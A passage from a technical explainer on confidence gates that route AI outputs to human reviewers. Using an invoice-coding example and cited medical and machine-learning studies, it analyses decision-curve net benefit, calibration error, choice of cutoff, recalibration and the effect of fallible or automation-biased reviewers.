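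A related mistake is to choose the threshold where the curve is highest. The gate's highest value in the table is 95.5, at a threshold of 0.5%. If the company's managers adopt that threshold when an error still costs them only $100, the gate escalates all 1,000 invoices and the savings drop from $7,000 to $5,000. The 95.5 applies to a company whose errors cost $1,000 each. Kerr and colleagues explain that the curve can't be used to find the right threshold because it can be drawn from predicted risks and actual outcomes alone, which contain no information about costs. For the same reason, they warn against choosing the threshold where a model has the largest advantage over the alternatives.

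Once the threshold is set, the best choice is the policy with the highest net benefit, even if its lead is small and the sample leaves some doubt about it. This assumes the calculation includes every important cost. Confidence scores can be expensive to produce, for example when they require asking a model the same question ten times. If the score cost $2 per invoice, the gate would save $5,000 instead of $7,000, no more than reviewing everything without a score. Vickers and Elkin's method accounts for this by subtracting the burden of the test from its net benefit. For the invoices, this means subtracting $2 divided by $95, or 21.05 net errors per 1,000 invoices.

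### Risk of disease and risk of error

Some medical studies draw decision curves with expert review as the action. The event they predict is usually the disease, not a mistake by the AI, so most of them don't evaluate a confidence gate, even though they look similar to studies that do.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, used measurements of cell nuclei to classify 569 breast samples, 212 of them malignant. In their decision curve, the intervention is escalation to an expert or a tissue examination. They focus on risk thresholds from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as much as about 19 needless escalations at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 at the 30% threshold. Over most of that range, escalating by predicted risk had a higher net benefit than escalating all samples or none.

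This is evidence that the predicted risks can help decide which samples need further examination, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence can be used to find the model's mistakes. For example, if the model gives a sample a 97% chance of being malignant, a rule based on disease risk sends it to an expert, but a confidence gate with a 95% cutoff accepts the verdict "malignant" without review.

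Li and colleagues published enough counts to estimate both kinds of net benefit for the same reviews. When the model called samples malignant at a risk of 50% or more, it made 12 errors in 569 samples, missing 9 cancers and raising 3 false alarms. With much lower cutoffs (median 8%), chosen to catch nearly all cancers, it flagged 258 samples. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 samples at a threshold of 8%, calculated here by assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that experts never err.

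| Samples sent to an expert | Number | Net benefit if the event is cancer | Net benefit if the event is an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 569 | 318.0 | −64.0 |
| All flagged by the low cutoffs | 258 | 361.7 | −20.3 |
| Flagged, but called benign at 50% | 52 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Reviewing the 258 flagged samples looks excellent in the cancer column and worse than no review in the error column, because the two columns use different baselines. In the cancer column, "review none" means that nobody acts on any of the cancers, so every cancer that reaches an expert counts as a gain. In the error column, "review none" means that the model's verdicts stand. The model already identifies 203 of the 212 cancers, so sending those 203 to an expert corrects nothing.

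The columns match for the 52 samples that the model called benign despite some risk of cancer, because a "benign" verdict is wrong exactly when the sample is malignant. Reviewing these samples would catch 7 of the model's 12 errors and require 45 unnecessary reviews. Of the three policies in the table, only this one beats accepting every verdict. In a real clinic, a doctor would probably want to confirm a "malignant" verdict before surgery anyway, and then the cancer column is the relevant one for deciding whom to examine further.

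A disease-risk curve can therefore double as an error curve if the system has only one output that takes effect without review. *ORBIT‐AMD* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It describes a system that uses eye scans to predict who will develop late macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, within five years. At a threshold of 5%, the system referred 1,394 of 11,553 people for enhanced review, including 56.4% of those who went on to develop late disease. By the formula, the net benefit is about 8 per 1,000 people, compared with −27 for referring everyone. If the only alternative to referral is routine monitoring, and "routine monitoring is enough" counts as the system's output, then that output is wrong when the person develops late disease, so the disease-risk curve is also the curve for a gate.

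The system also assigns each person one of four disease stages, but the curve for future disease doesn't measure whether those stages are correct. In the same group of UK participants, before people who already had late disease were excluded, 86.3% of the stages were correct, but the system recognized only 28.7% of early cases and 19.2% of intermediate ones. To judge a confidence gate for staging, Cui and colleagues would need the probability that each person's stage was wrong and a record of which stages were wrong. They mention human review triggered by uncertainty as a possible future improvement.

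The point where the "review all" line crosses zero shows which event a published curve is about. That point is the disease's prevalence if the event is disease, and the AI's base error rate if the event is a mistake. For Li and colleagues' samples, the two points are 37.3% and 2.1%.

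## Why can a well-calibrated gate be useless and a badly calibrated one useful?

Suppose another vendor offers the company a system that makes the same 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 invoices but states an error probability of 10% for every invoice. Since 10% of the invoices are wrong, this uniform system is perfectly calibrated, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The original system is badly calibrated. It states 6% for 200 invoices, of which 40% are wrong, and 1% for 800 invoices, of which 2.5% are wrong. The gaps are 34 and 1.5 percentage points, so

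ECE = (0.2 × 0.34) + (0.8 × 0.015) = 0.08.

When a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the review threshold is 5%. The uniform system gives every invoice a 10% chance of error, which is above the threshold, so its gate reviews all 1,000 invoices and saves $5,000. The original system's gate reviews 200 invoices and saves $7,000. The company would save $2,000 less with the better-calibrated system, and it could save the same $5,000 without any confidence scores by reviewing everything. The uniform system is no more helpful at other costs, because its gate reviews every invoice when the threshold is below 10% and none when it is above 10%.

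The uniform system can't rank the invoices, so its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.83 for the original system. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) use a system that always outputs the base rate to argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for scores to be useful. They would use calibration metrics only during development, to check whether the scores need repair.

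### The error rates on each side of the cutoff

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rearranges the net benefit formula in a way that explains the result. Hoessly writes about treating patients, but the algebra is the same for reviewing AI outputs. Let q be the share of outputs that the gate escalates and v the share of those that are wrong. Wrong outputs escalated are then qv of all outputs, and correct outputs escalated are q(1 − v), so

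$$\text{net benefit} = qv - q(1-v)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q\,(v-t)}{1-t}$$

For the original system, q is 0.2 and v is 0.4. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.2 × 0.35/0.95 = 0.0737, as before. In dollars, each review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $40, because 40% of the reviewed invoices are wrong, for a net saving of $35. The 200 reviews therefore save $7,000.

Whether the gate also beats reviewing everything depends on the outputs it accepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), gives the difference. If u is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the gate's advantage over reviewing everything is

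$$\frac{(1-q)(t-u)}{1-t}$$

For the invoices, u is 2.5%. Accepting an invoice saves a $5 review and costs $2.50 in errors on average, so accepting 800 of them saves $2,000.

A gate therefore beats "review none" when the error rate among the outputs it escalates is above the threshold. It beats "review all" when the error rate among the outputs it accepts is below the threshold. The original system meets both conditions at a 5% threshold, since 40% of the invoices it escalates are wrong and 2.5% of those it accepts are wrong.

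The stated probabilities don't appear in either condition. They matter only because they determine which side of the cutoff an output falls on. If the original system stated 99% instead of 6%, and 0% instead of 1%, its ECE would rise to about 0.14, but the gate would still escalate the same 200 invoices and save $7,000. If the system stated the true rates of 40% and 2.5%, its ECE would be zero and the savings would be the same.

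Stated probabilities do affect what a manager expects from a gate before trying it. In the earlier version, Hoessly splits net benefit into the amount that the stated probabilities imply and a correction for their inaccuracy. A manager who believes the stated 6% expects each review to prevent a $6 loss, for a net saving of $1, or $200 for all 200 reviews. The other $6,800 comes from these invoices being wrong far more often than 6% of the time. A manager who looked only at the scores could reasonably decide that $200 didn't justify setting up a gate.

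### When miscalibration costs money

The original system's poor calibration does no harm at a threshold of 5% because its stated probabilities, 6% and 1%, are on the same sides of the threshold as the true rates. If an error costs $25, the threshold is 20%, and the 200 invoices with a stated 6% fall below it even though their true error rate is above it. The gate then reviews nothing and saves nothing. With recalibrated scores, it would spend $1,000 reviewing those invoices and prevent $2,000 of losses, so miscalibration costs the company $1,000.

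Overstating the chance of error can do more damage. Suppose a system assigns every invoice a 30% chance of error. At a threshold of 20%, the gate sends all 1,000 to review, which costs $5,000 and prevents $2,500 of losses. The company would be $2,500 better off reviewing none of them.

The table compares the four sets of scores. All of them come with the same 100 wrong invoices.

| Stated error probability | ECE | Saved if an error costs $100 | Saved if an error costs $25 |
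|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 6% for 200, 1% for 800 | 0.08 | $7,000 | $0 |
| 40% for 200, 2.5% for 800 | 0 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% for all | 0.20 | $5,000 | −$2,500 |

Neither calibrated system ever does worse than reviewing nothing or reviewing everything. Hoessly explains that this is true in general. If the outputs at every stated probability are wrong at the stated rate, a gate that uses the cost threshold will on average do at least as well as both policies. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove the stronger result that no other cutoff on the same scores would do better. Perfect calibration thus protects a company from a harmful gate, but the gate may still be no better than a policy that needs no scores.

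How much does miscalibration cost when it does cost something? Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived the answer for any decision between two options. Take a group of outputs with the same stated error probability. If the stated probability and the group's actual error rate are on the same side of the threshold, miscalibration costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the loss per output, in the terms of a gate, is

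$$L \times |\text{actual error rate} - t|$$

where L is the cost of an error. For the 200 invoices at a threshold of 20%, that is $25 × (0.40 − 0.20) = $5 each, or $1,000 in total.

The original system's ECE is 0.08 regardless of what an error costs, but the effect of its miscalibration varies. If an error costs between $200 and $500, the gate accepts 800 invoices that it should escalate. If an error costs between $12.50 and about $83, it accepts 200 that it should escalate. Outside these ranges, the miscalibration costs nothing by this formula.

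A small change in the cost of an error can therefore have a large effect on the cost of miscalibration. When an error costs $100, miscalibration costs nothing. When an error costs $80, the threshold rises to 6.25%, just above the stated 6%, so the gate accepts the 200 invoices, which costs $5,400 more than reviewing them. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* similarly points out that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration for risks close to the threshold, where even a small misstatement can change the decision.

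Perez-Lebel and colleagues also explain why the uniform system is weak. It gives the same score to 200 invoices with an error rate of 40% and 800 with an error rate of 2.5%. They call the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss. ECE can't detect it because ECE uses only the average for each score. The total loss from imperfect scores is the sum of a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. The system that states 30% for every invoice has both kinds of loss. When an error costs $25, it does $3,500 worse than the accurate two-level scores. Restating its 30% as 10% would recover $2,500, and the remaining $1,000 is due to grouping.

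### Miscalibrated models in medicine

Miscalibration is usually more harmful than the two-level invoice scores make it look. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied its effects in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They calculated every patient's true risk, then made the risks too high, too low, too extreme or too close to the average, without changing how the patients ranked. They report that miscalibration always reduced net benefit.

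This doesn't contradict the invoice result. The simulated risks varied continuously, so almost any distortion moved some patients across the threshold. The original invoice system states no probability between 1% and 6%, so small distortions don't move any invoices across a threshold of 5%. Even in the simulations, one badly distorted model, whose risks were too extreme, had the same net benefit as the perfectly calibrated model at a threshold of 28%, where it happened to be accurate. Most real confidence scores take many values, so a company that calculates its cutoff from costs should expect miscalibration to reduce its net benefit.

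A miscalibrated model was sometimes worse than using no model. Treating everyone could be better if the model understated risk and the threshold was below the event rate, and treating no one could be better if the model overstated risk and the threshold was above the event rate. For a gate, the event rate is the base error rate, and understating the risk of error is overconfidence. An overconfident system is therefore most likely to do harm when errors are expensive, because the threshold is then low. For example, when an error costs $250, the original invoice system saves $1,000 less than reviewing everything.

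Hoessly's two conditions explain these results. If the model is overconfident, the gate accepts outputs that have a high chance of error, which can raise the error rate among accepted outputs above the threshold. If the error probabilities are overstated, the gate sends many correct outputs to reviewers, which can lower the error rate among escalated outputs below the threshold.

In the simulations, predicted risks that were too close to the average never made a model harmful. They only moved its decisions closer to treating everyone at low thresholds and no one at high thresholds. The uniform invoice system is the extreme case. Miscalibration also did less damage when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

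Similar failures occur with real patients. Van Calster and Vickers cite a study of British patients in which 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. A version of the Framingham risk score, a widely used calculator, overstated their risk. At thresholds of about 20% and above, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one.

In a case study, Van Calster and Vickers looked at men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but this doesn't help a man whose nodes contain only benign tissue. They built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict which men had only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Benign tissue was much rarer there (27% against 52%), and the model's predictions were too extreme. It did worse than one of the simple policies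 at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. After they recalibrated the predictions, it no longer did worse at any threshold. They recalibrated and tested the model on the same Indiana patients, so recalibration might work less well on new patients.

*Decision curve analysis* takes its two example prostate cancer models from a study by Nam and colleagues (2011), *Prospective Multi-Institutional Study Evaluating the Performance of Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators*. The study tested two published risk calculators on 2,130 men who had biopsies at five centers, of whom 867 (40.7%) had cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator ranked the men by risk better than the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) calculator did, and it also had a higher net benefit at thresholds above 30%. Below 30%, neither calculator had a higher net benefit than giving everyone a biopsy.

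Van Calster and Vickers attribute part of the problem to miscalibration. Sunnybrook understated risk at thresholds below the 40.7% event rate, PCPT overstated it above that rate, and each was harmful in part of the range it got wrong. By Hoessly's rule, if a calculator puts some men below a 20% risk and still doesn't beat biopsying everyone at that threshold, at least 20% of those men have cancer. A doctor who uses that threshold would, by their own standard, be wrong to spare those men a biopsy because of the calculator.

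### Choosing a cutoff from the ECE alone

A manager who knows only that a system's ECE is 0.08 can't tell which scores are wrong or in which direction. Rothblum and Yona worked out which cutoff has the smallest worst-case regret in this situation. They define regret as the difference in net benefit between the chosen cutoff and the one that would have been best in hindsight.

Their answer depends on how the largest plausible ECE, α, compares with the cost threshold t. If t is between α and 1 − α, the safest cutoff is t itself. If t is below α, the safest cutoff is lower, so the gate should escalate more. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the system states 4% for an invoice. With trustworthy scores, the gate should accept it. If the scores might be far off, a needless review wastes $5 at most, while accepting a wrong invoice costs $95 more than reviewing it. Caution therefore favors a review.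 (When t is above 1 − α, a needless review is the bigger danger, and the safest cutoff is higher.)

For thresholds below α, the safest cutoff is

$$1 + \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{t}$$

or the smallest nonzero probability that the system can state, if that is larger. With an ECE of 0.08 and a threshold of 5%, the formula gives a negative number, so the smallest probability applies. If the system can state probabilities in steps of 0.1%, the cutoff is 0.1%. The gate then escalates all 1,000 invoices and saves $5,000 instead of $7,000. At a threshold of 20%, which is between 8% and 92%, the rule leaves the cutoff alone. The gate reviews nothing and misses the $1,000 it could save.

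The rule gives poor results for the invoices in both cases because it has to work for every possible system with an ECE of 0.08. A manager who had checked even a modest number of the invoices with a stated 6% would have seen that many were wrong and set a better cutoff.

Rothblum and Yona's analysis gives a good reason to worry about small calibration errors when the stakes are high. In their example, the threshold is close to 100% and a slight miscalibration causes a large loss. The same can happen when the threshold is near zero. Suppose a system assigns every output an error probability of 0%, but 1% of outputs are wrong. Its ECE is only 0.01. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $10,000, the gate accepts every output and loses an average of $100 on each, while reviewing them all would have cost $5 each.

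The cautious cutoff was tested on data from 2,159 people with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. When the model was trained on few patients, the cautious cutoff increased average net benefit. When it was trained on more patients, guarding against a large ECE reduced net benefit. The model was also poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds it did them more harm than using no model. A cutoff that allowed for an ECE of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. The cautious cutoff is therefore most useful for a new system or a new group of cases, when a company has good reason to doubt the scores but hasn't yet collected the data to correct them.

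### Recalibrating the scores or tuning the cutoff

A company with past cases and known correct answers can do better than guard against the worst case. It can recalibrate the scores, or keep them and choose the cutoff that would have saved the most money on those cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the score beats recalibrating it and applying the cost threshold. They also prove that moving the cutoff on the original scores can do just as well if the actual error rate never falls as the stated one rises.

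The invoices meet this condition. When an error costs $25, the company can recalibrate the scores, changing 6% to 40% and 1% to 2.5%, and then apply the 20% threshold. Or it can test the three possible policies on past invoices. Reviewing none saves nothing, reviewing the 200 saves $1,000 and reviewing all loses $2,500, so the best cutoff is between 1% and 6% on the original scores. Both methods escalate the same 200 invoices. Tuning the cutoff leaves the ECE at 0.08, but the calibration error no longer affects which invoices are reviewed.

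Tuning the cutoff instead of recalibrating doesn't reduce the labeling needed, since both require cases with known answers. Recalibration has an advantage when lower confidence doesn't go with a higher chance of error. Suppose the system gives low confidence to invoices in an unfamiliar layout but nearly always codes them correctly, and gives higher confidence to another group that it often codes wrongly. No single cutoff on the original scores can escalate the second group without also escalating the first. Recalibration makes this possible by giving the second group the higher error probability.

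If true risk rises with stated risk, a risk score used with a cutoff calculated from costs needs to be calibrated only at that cutoff. Van Calster and Vickers cite a result by Baker and colleagues that, under this condition, a score that is accurate at the cutoff is as useful as it can be. With a 5% cutoff, outputs with a stated error probability of 5% should be wrong 5% of the time. A company checking calibration should therefore concentrate on outputs near its cutoff. ECE averages over all outputs, most of which may be far from the cutoff.

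Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that ECE and three other measures of calibration error had very little correlation with the gain from recalibrating. An estimate based on their own formula, which counts only groups on the wrong side of the threshold, accounted for 88% of the variation in that gain. They tested six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. The decision was whether to treat a text as hate speech, so the predicted event was hate speech, not an AI error.

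They also found that isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a never-decreasing curve to the observed rates, gained more than the newer recalibration methods they tried. Methods that used the text as well as the score, such as retraining the model's last layer, gained even more, but one of them took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibration uses only the score, so it can't make the uniform invoice system useful. It can replace the 10% score with another number, but every invoice will still have the same score. A company choosing between two systems should usually prefer the one that ranks errors better, since poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking.

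In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) argues that calibration, not threshold tuning, is the part worth engineering. The study routes searches between two language models, so the "reviewer" is a larger model that costs about three times as much to run. The models extracted details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 searches in photo-management software. Kotte used isotonic regression to turn the small model's token probabilities into error probabilities, which reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. At the chosen level of accuracy, the system cost 31% less than sending every search to the large model.

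The results don't support that conclusion. Isotonic regression merges some scores but otherwise keeps their order, so any cutoff on the calibrated scores corresponds to a cutoff on the original ones. Kotte also tuned the cutoff on 15,000 labeled searches. A comparison method that used the uncalibrated scores cost 28% less than the large model, so calibration can account for at most about 3 of the 31 percentage points. Even that difference probably comes from how the two methods chose their cutoffs.

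The 31% saving is also too high. For an escalated search, Kotte's cost formula includes only the large model's cost, although the small model must run first to produce the score. The published costs imply that the system escalated about 53% of searches. Adding the small model's cost for those searches reduces the saving to about 13%.

A better argument for calibrating first is that error costs vary. A wrong category might cost $25 on one invoice and $1,000 on another, so their review thresholds are 20% and 0.5%. If the scores are calibrated, software can compare each invoice's error probability with its own threshold. Otherwise, the company needs a separate cutoff for every cost, and finding those cutoffs amounts to recalibrating the scores.

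A gate that beats both simple policies may still have room to improve. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point to a medical model that did better than treating everyone or treating no one, but would have done substantially better with recalibrated risks. They recommend checking calibration even when a model beats both policies.

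If a company has labeled cases and its costs are stable, it can tune the cutoff directly and mostly ignore ECE. If its costs vary between cases or change often, it should use those labels to recalibrate the scores, especially in the range where its thresholds fall. Either correction can go out of date when the cases change, as the Norwegian cancer model did in Indiana. A company without labeled cases has to rely on the stated probabilities near its cutoff. A vendor's ECE is weak evidence that those probabilities are right, because it is an average over someone else's data.

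## What if the human reviewers make mistakes too?

So far, the bookkeeper in the invoice example has never made a mistake. A real bookkeeper would approve some wrong categories and replace some correct ones. The catch rate (a) is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and the spoil rate (b) is the chance that a reviewer makes a correct output wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper's catch rate is 80% and spoil rate is 2%.

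A review still costs c and an error L. If the output has error probability r, the review removes an error with probability ra and adds one with probability (1 − r)b. It is worth its cost when

$$raL - (1-r)bL > c$$

Solving for r gives the new review threshold:

$$t = \frac{c/L + b}{a + b}$$

For the invoices, the formula gives 0.07/0.82, or 8.5%, instead of 5%. With a perfect reviewer (a = 1, b = 0), it reduces to c/L. The version with two separate rates is derived here from the same comparison of costs that Chow made. The published rules discussed below use a single figure for reviewer accuracy.

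A small spoil rate affects the threshold about as much as a large share of missed errors. If the bookkeeper missed one error in five and spoiled nothing, the threshold would be 6.25%. If the bookkeeper caught every error but spoiled 2% of the correct categories, it would be 6.9%. At low error probabilities, nearly everything the bookkeeper sees is correct, so there are far more chances to spoil a correct category than to catch an error.

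For the same reason, some reviews would be pointless even if they were free. The 800 invoices with a stated error probability of 1% include 20 errors. By reviewing them all, the bookkeeper would correct 16 errors and create 15.6 new ones on average.

### Net benefit with fallible reviewers

Escalating a wrong output now gains aL − c, which is $75 for an invoice instead of $95. Escalating a correct output loses c + bL, which is $7 instead of $5. If t is the new threshold, the ratio of the loss to the gain is still t/(1 − t), so the net benefit formula has the same form. To convert net benefit to money, the company multiplies it by aL − c.

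For the gate that escalates 200 invoices, 80 of them wrong, the net benefit is

$$\frac{80}{1000} - \frac{120}{1000} \times \frac{7}{75} = 0.0688$$

At $75 for each net error caught, the gate saves $5,160 per 1,000 invoices.

| Policy | Saved with a perfect bookkeeper | Saved with a = 80%, b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that reviews 200 invoices | $7,000 | $5,160 |
| Review all | $5,000 | $1,200 |
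| Review none | $0 | $0 |

When the bookkeeper makes mistakes, reviewing everything loses far more of its value than the gate does, because the bookkeeper could wrongly change any of 900 correct categories, compared with 120 under the gate.

But a manager who raises the threshold to 8.5% and changes nothing else will save nothing. The system assigns the 200 invoices an error probability of 6%, so the gate now accepts them all. The old 5% threshold was too low because it ignored the bookkeeper's mistakes, but it still saved $5,160 because the 6% estimate was also much too low and the two errors happened to offset each other. The manager should correct the 6% to the observed 40% before using the new threshold, or keep a cutoff that has worked on past invoices.

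### How accurate must a reviewer be?

Financial documents contain errors that a reviewer can easily miss, such as a lost minus sign or 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for when a person should check such a reading:

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

Here q is the chance that the system's reading is correct, and r_H is the chance that the reading is wrong after review. The reviewer's accuracy is therefore 1 − r_H, and a review is worth its cost when this accuracy exceeds q by more than c/L.

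For the invoices, the required margin is 5 percentage points. The AI is right on 60% of the 200 escalated invoices, and review raises that to 90.8%. The gain of 30.8 points is worth $30.80 per invoice, or $25.80 after paying for the review. Over 200 invoices, that is the same $5,160. On the other 800, review would raise accuracy from 97.5% to 97.55%, which is worth 5 cents per invoice, and each review costs $5.

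Lonkar's rule and the threshold above are the same if a = 1 − r_H and b = r_H, that is, if the reviewer is as likely to leave a wrong reading wrong as to spoil a right one. The bookkeeper in the example leaves 20% of wrong categories wrong but spoils 2% of correct ones, so the error rate after review depends on how many categories were wrong before it. That rate is 9.2% for the 200 escalated invoices and 2.45% for the 800. If the company measured 9.2% on the escalated invoices and applied that rate to every invoice, it would set the threshold at 14.2% instead of 8.5%. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and has no data on how often reviewers err.

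If reviews were free, the required margin would be zero. For this case, Yu and colleagues prove that escalating a set of outputs raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the AI on that set, because their answers replace the AI's only there. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases or on a hiring test isn't enough to show whether escalation would raise accuracy.

### A test on river temperatures

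The river study by Yu and colleagues is a good test of this condition because the AI was already accurate. They set the penalty at 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed danger. They compared Chow's rule with a trained estimator that used six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's measurements were.

The trained estimator ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but its gate led to larger total losses than Chow's rule even with perfect reviewers (0.567 units a day against 0.416). It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule, and its losses from accepted errors were also larger (0.127 units a day against 0.106). AUROC averages over all the errors, while the gate's losses depended heavily on how well the estimator estimated the chance of error for "safe" verdicts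 near the 1% threshold.

Yu and colleagues then simulated reviewers who gave the wrong verdict on a fixed share of days. The model was right on 93.05% of the days that the trained estimator escalated, so reviewers had to be more accurate than that to improve on it. The simulation agreed. Without review, 92.7% of final verdicts were right. With reviewers who were 90% accurate, the figure fell to 91.3%, and with 95% accuracy it rose to 93.6%. (A forecast based only on the month was right 94.1% of the time.)

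This break-even point gives false alarms and missed dangers equal weight. When their costs differ, a gate can lower accuracy and still save money. In the published figures, trusting every verdict at the model's ordinary 50% cutoff cost about 2.63 units a day. The trained gate cost 1.99, even with reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, because the reviewers still caught most of the dangers the model missed.

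The automatic rule with a cost-adjusted cutoff had a cost of only 0.596 and used no reviews. The costs for perfect and 70%-accurate reviewers imply that the trained gate beats this rule only if reviewers are right more than about 99.4% of the time. Taking the reviewers' 70% accuracy into account when choosing which days to escalate reduced the gate's cost to 1.56, still far above 0.596.

Reviewing a "danger" verdict is especially risky because a reviewer saves 3 units by correcting a false alarm but loses 100 by wrongly canceling a true one. With perfect reviewers, a "danger" verdict is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 33%. But by Yu and colleagues' cost formula, even a verdict with a 50% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing only if the reviewer is more than 99% accurate.

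The requirement was much lower at ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Reviewers there would have matched the model's accuracy by being right 17% to 66% of the time, depending on the station. Chow's rule escalated at most 36% of days at any station, because the model often stayed confident when it was wrong. The trained gate had an extra check for data unlike its training data, which flagged every day at every station, so the gate became a "review all" policy with a cost of 1 unit a day. With perfect reviewers, that was the lowest cost of the methods tested at eight of the ten stations.

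With fallible reviewers, the advantage mostly disappeared. Yu and colleagues had every method send the same share of days to review (10%, 30% or 50%). When reviewers were 80% accurate, neither Chow's rule nor the trained gate was the best method at any of these shares. The reviewers were simulated and equally likely to err on easy and hard days, which may not be true of real reviewers.

### Cases that are hard for people too

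A gate escalates the outputs the AI is unsure about, and people often find the same cases difficult. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues compared AI models with 66 doctors who classified ovarian tumors from ultrasound images. The doctors made more errors on the images where the AI was less certain. But they still did better than the AI on the images where it was least certain, so a gate that sent those images to a doctor outperformed both the doctors and the AI working alone.

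As the gate referred more patients, it began to include some whom the AI would have classified better than the doctors, and the results got worse. Konuk and colleagues call the best level of referral a "sweet spot." With one confidence method, the AI decided 60% of cases at the sweet spot, and with another, temperature scaling, it decided 95%. Temperature scaling had about twice the ECE of the best-calibrated method (0.053 against 0.027), yet it gave the best results when combined with doctors at familiar hospitals. A hospital that chose by ECE would therefore have picked a different method, although the differences between methods were small.

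People are sometimes less accurate than the AI even on the cases where it is least confident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), online participants and GPT-5-mini answered questions on science, factual claims, long documents and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. Escalating those questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by about 9 points.

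Over the whole test, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy to at most 69.3%, from 68.9% for the AI alone. These participants weren't specialists, and some of the questions require graduate-level knowledge, so a company's own experts may do much better. But the company can't assume that a person will do better just because the AI is unsure.

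### When the AI abstains

A gate can hide the AI's answer from the reviewer to encourage an independent judgment. Researchers who simulate such a gate usually assume that reviewers will then decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each of three conditions was contributing to it: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

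The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the reliable ones. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions from a set that the researchers had chosen because nearly all of them were wrong. Before continuing, these clinicians had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood the message didn't mean the patient was free of the disease.

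The table covers only the judgments for which the AI's prediction was unreliable.

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diseases missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians who saw the abstention message missed more disease than they did without AI. The share of diseases missed rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could have been due to chance. The share of needed treatments missed rose by 35%, which was statistically significant.

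This change barely affects overall accuracy. For 100 cases with the disease and 100 without it, the table implies 66 wrong diagnoses without AI and 67 when the AI abstains. But if a missed disease does ten times as much harm as a false positive, total harm rises by 15%.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the question they had to answer. Others may have focused on the diseases that still had a prediction. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. The study was an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients, but it is still good evidence that a gate's designers shouldn't simply reuse accuracy figures for people working without AI.

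### When reviewers see the AI's answer

In many workflows, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change it. This saves time but makes automation bias more likely, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Automation bias lowers the catch rate because reviewers approve errors they would have avoided working alone.

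Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

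If the bookkeeper's catch rate fell to the same levels while the spoil rate stayed at 2%, reviewing the 200 invoices would save $2,400 at a catch rate of 45.5% and $344 at 19.8%, instead of $5,160.

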